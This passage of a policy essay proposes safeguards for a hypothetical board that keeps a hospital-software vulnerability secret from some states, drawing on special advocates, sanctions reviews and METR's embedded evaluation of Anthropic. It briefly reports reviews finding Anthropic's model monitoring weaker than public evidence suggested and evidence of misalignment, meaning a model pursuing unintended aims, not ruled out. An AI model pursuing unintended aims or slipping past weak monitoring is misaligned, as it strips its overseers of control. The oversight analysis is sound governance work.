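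Anyone may challenge the decision by arguing that the restriction is too broad, that the committee is not independent enough, or that secrecy should not continue after the review date. A challenge leads to another review by a committee in which at least half the members had no part in the original decision.

An excluded state can argue the last two grounds from the public log, but it would usually need the file to show that a restriction is too broad. The new committee can read the file, but up to half of its members may be defending their own earlier decision, and a board would do better to exclude all of those members. The lead researcher should also give evidence without signing, because they may want secrecy for commercial reasons or publication for professional ones.

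The template also has no entry for the harm that secrecy may cause. In the hospital case, a committee could complete all five parts without mentioning patients in Zambia. A sixth part should name who remains exposed while the restriction lasts and what the board will send them. Zambia could then challenge that entry with its own hospital records.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose that a company could mention evidence in a paper that nobody outside the organisation may read, even in confidence, but could not use it to claim that a model is safe enough to release. The European court similarly refused to rely on evidence that judges had not seen. A board could apply the same rule to its members' intelligence services. If a service would not let the board's reviewer examine its claim that criminals wanted the hospital method, the claim might justify a few days of silence but not a year.

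### What evaluators inside AI companies may publish

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders read confidential material and publish conclusions about it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish all safety-relevant information because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive.

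Six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in categories defined beforehand, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them, so the company under review makes the final decision about what is secret. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

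#### When the private version looked worse

METR had already reviewed some of Anthropic's confidential evidence on less favourable terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the private version of a report Anthropic had written in August. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

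The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities. They thought the company's evidence was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the private version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

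A foreign ministry that read only the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was, even if every sentence in that version was true. The ministry could not correct for this by assuming that missing evidence is always unfavorable. METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's earlier February report inadequate and would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

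A state that receives a restricted version of the hospital finding would have the same difficulty. That version might list only the tests in which the repair worked, because describing the failures would reveal the method. Zambia would then trust the repair too much. The board's reviewer could prevent this without disclosing details by stating whether the full file is more worrying, less worrying or about as worrying as the restricted version.

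#### The November redactions

METR used its wider access to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

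Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers must trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. On the same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

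Redaction can also make a company sound more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic put the acceleration of research below a factor of two in the public version, but conceded in the private one that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

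A British parliamentary committee has since tried to see the evidence. On December 4, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf to provide the full report, while accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply of the same title that day, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that a good reason not to publish something is not necessarily a reason to withhold it from a committee.

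Byrne's distinction is sound, and a need-to-know board would depend on it. Anthropic could reasonably ask who would read the copy and how the committee would protect it. But neither side can take the disagreement to an independent person. Britain's parliament still has to rely on letters even though its government works closely with Anthropic, and Zambia's parliament would be less likely to get an answer.

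Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, draws on experience with METR's investigations to argue that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but they should be able to check difficult scientific judgements themselves. Publishing evidence also shows which evaluators are competent and makes it harder for companies to hire friendly ones. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. In the hospital case, the board could still publish how many machines it tested, how often the repair worked and how many hospitals had installed it.

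### Safeguards a board could adopt

These precedents suggest five safeguards, each of which answers a different complaint from an excluded state.

| Safeguard | Objection it meets | Objection it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | "We cannot answer a vague claim of danger" | "We cannot check whether the reasons are true" |
| Expiry dates | "A temporary restriction will become permanent" | "Members can keep renewing it" |
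| Cleared advocates | "Nobody who read the file argued for us" | "We cannot tell how well our advocate argued" |
| Published counts | "The board may treat our region worse than others" | "The figures cannot show whether our own refusal was right" |
| Later release | "Nobody will ever answer for a bad decision" | "The answer will come too late for our patients" |

Written reasons help a state only if it can act on them. If the board writes that Zambia's ministry would store the method on computers with shared passwords, the ministry can replace the computers and apply again. It can do nothing with a statement that the method is too dangerous to share. The board may need to give specific reasons privately, since attackers could learn from published ones where Zambia's security is weak.

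An expiry date forces members to justify continued secrecy, provided that secrecy ends when a vote is tied or missed. This rule should cover secrecy about the danger and about defensive instructions, but not about the method itself, since it would be reckless to let that become public if members simply failed to meet. The first renewal could also require a majority, and any later one two-thirds.

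#### Advocates who may read the file

Britain has used special advocates since the late 1990s in immigration cases that rest on secret evidence. These are lawyers with security clearance who read the secret material and argue for the person concerned. After reading it, they generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission. In 2009, in *A and Others v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that the procedure was unfair to detainees who knew too little about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions.

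Zambia's advocate should therefore talk to hospital technicians in Lusaka before opening the file. Later questions could go through a member of the board's staff, who would check that they reveal nothing about the method. Zambia should also choose the advocate, from a pool of people the board has already cleared, because it would have little reason to trust someone the board picked.

Each advocate is another person who could leak. If five reviewers each have a 2 per cent chance of leaking, as in the earlier illustration, adding an advocate raises the combined risk from about 10 per cent to 11 per cent. That increase seems acceptable for the sake of having someone argue the other side. Giving each of twenty excluded states its own advocate would raise the risk to about 40 per cent, so states would have to share advocates. India and Zambia might not want to share one, since India would probably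 ask for the method and Zambia for help with repairs.

#### Counts and later release

Published counts of the board's decisions can reveal a pattern that no single case would show. Suppose the board grants 18 of 20 requests for full access from Western Europe and 3 of 20 from Africa. The difference might reflect weaker security in African ministries rather than bias, but the board would have to explain it and could pay for better security. Universities already publish their biosafety committees' minutes, which contain far more detail, but a review board should be more careful. A monthly figure showing one new restriction on hospital software would alert attackers, so yearly totals by region would be safer.

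Releasing the records later would partly meet Buchanan and Keohane's demand that outsiders be able to hold an institution to account. Once hospitals had retired the affected software, the board could publish the file, the votes and any dissents. If the method still worked on other systems, the board could publish only its reasoning. Members who expect publication may put less in writing, so an independent archive should receive a sealed copy of each decision on the day the board makes it.

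Even a successful challenge might do little for a hospital that attackers shut down while the board wrongly withheld a warning. The UN Ombudsperson can recommend removing a name from the sanctions list but cannot award compensation for the years a person spent on it. A board could set aside part of the annual fees from suppliers and AI companies to pay for restoring the hospital's systems. The reviewer who had read the file would decide whether an earlier warning could have prevented the attack.
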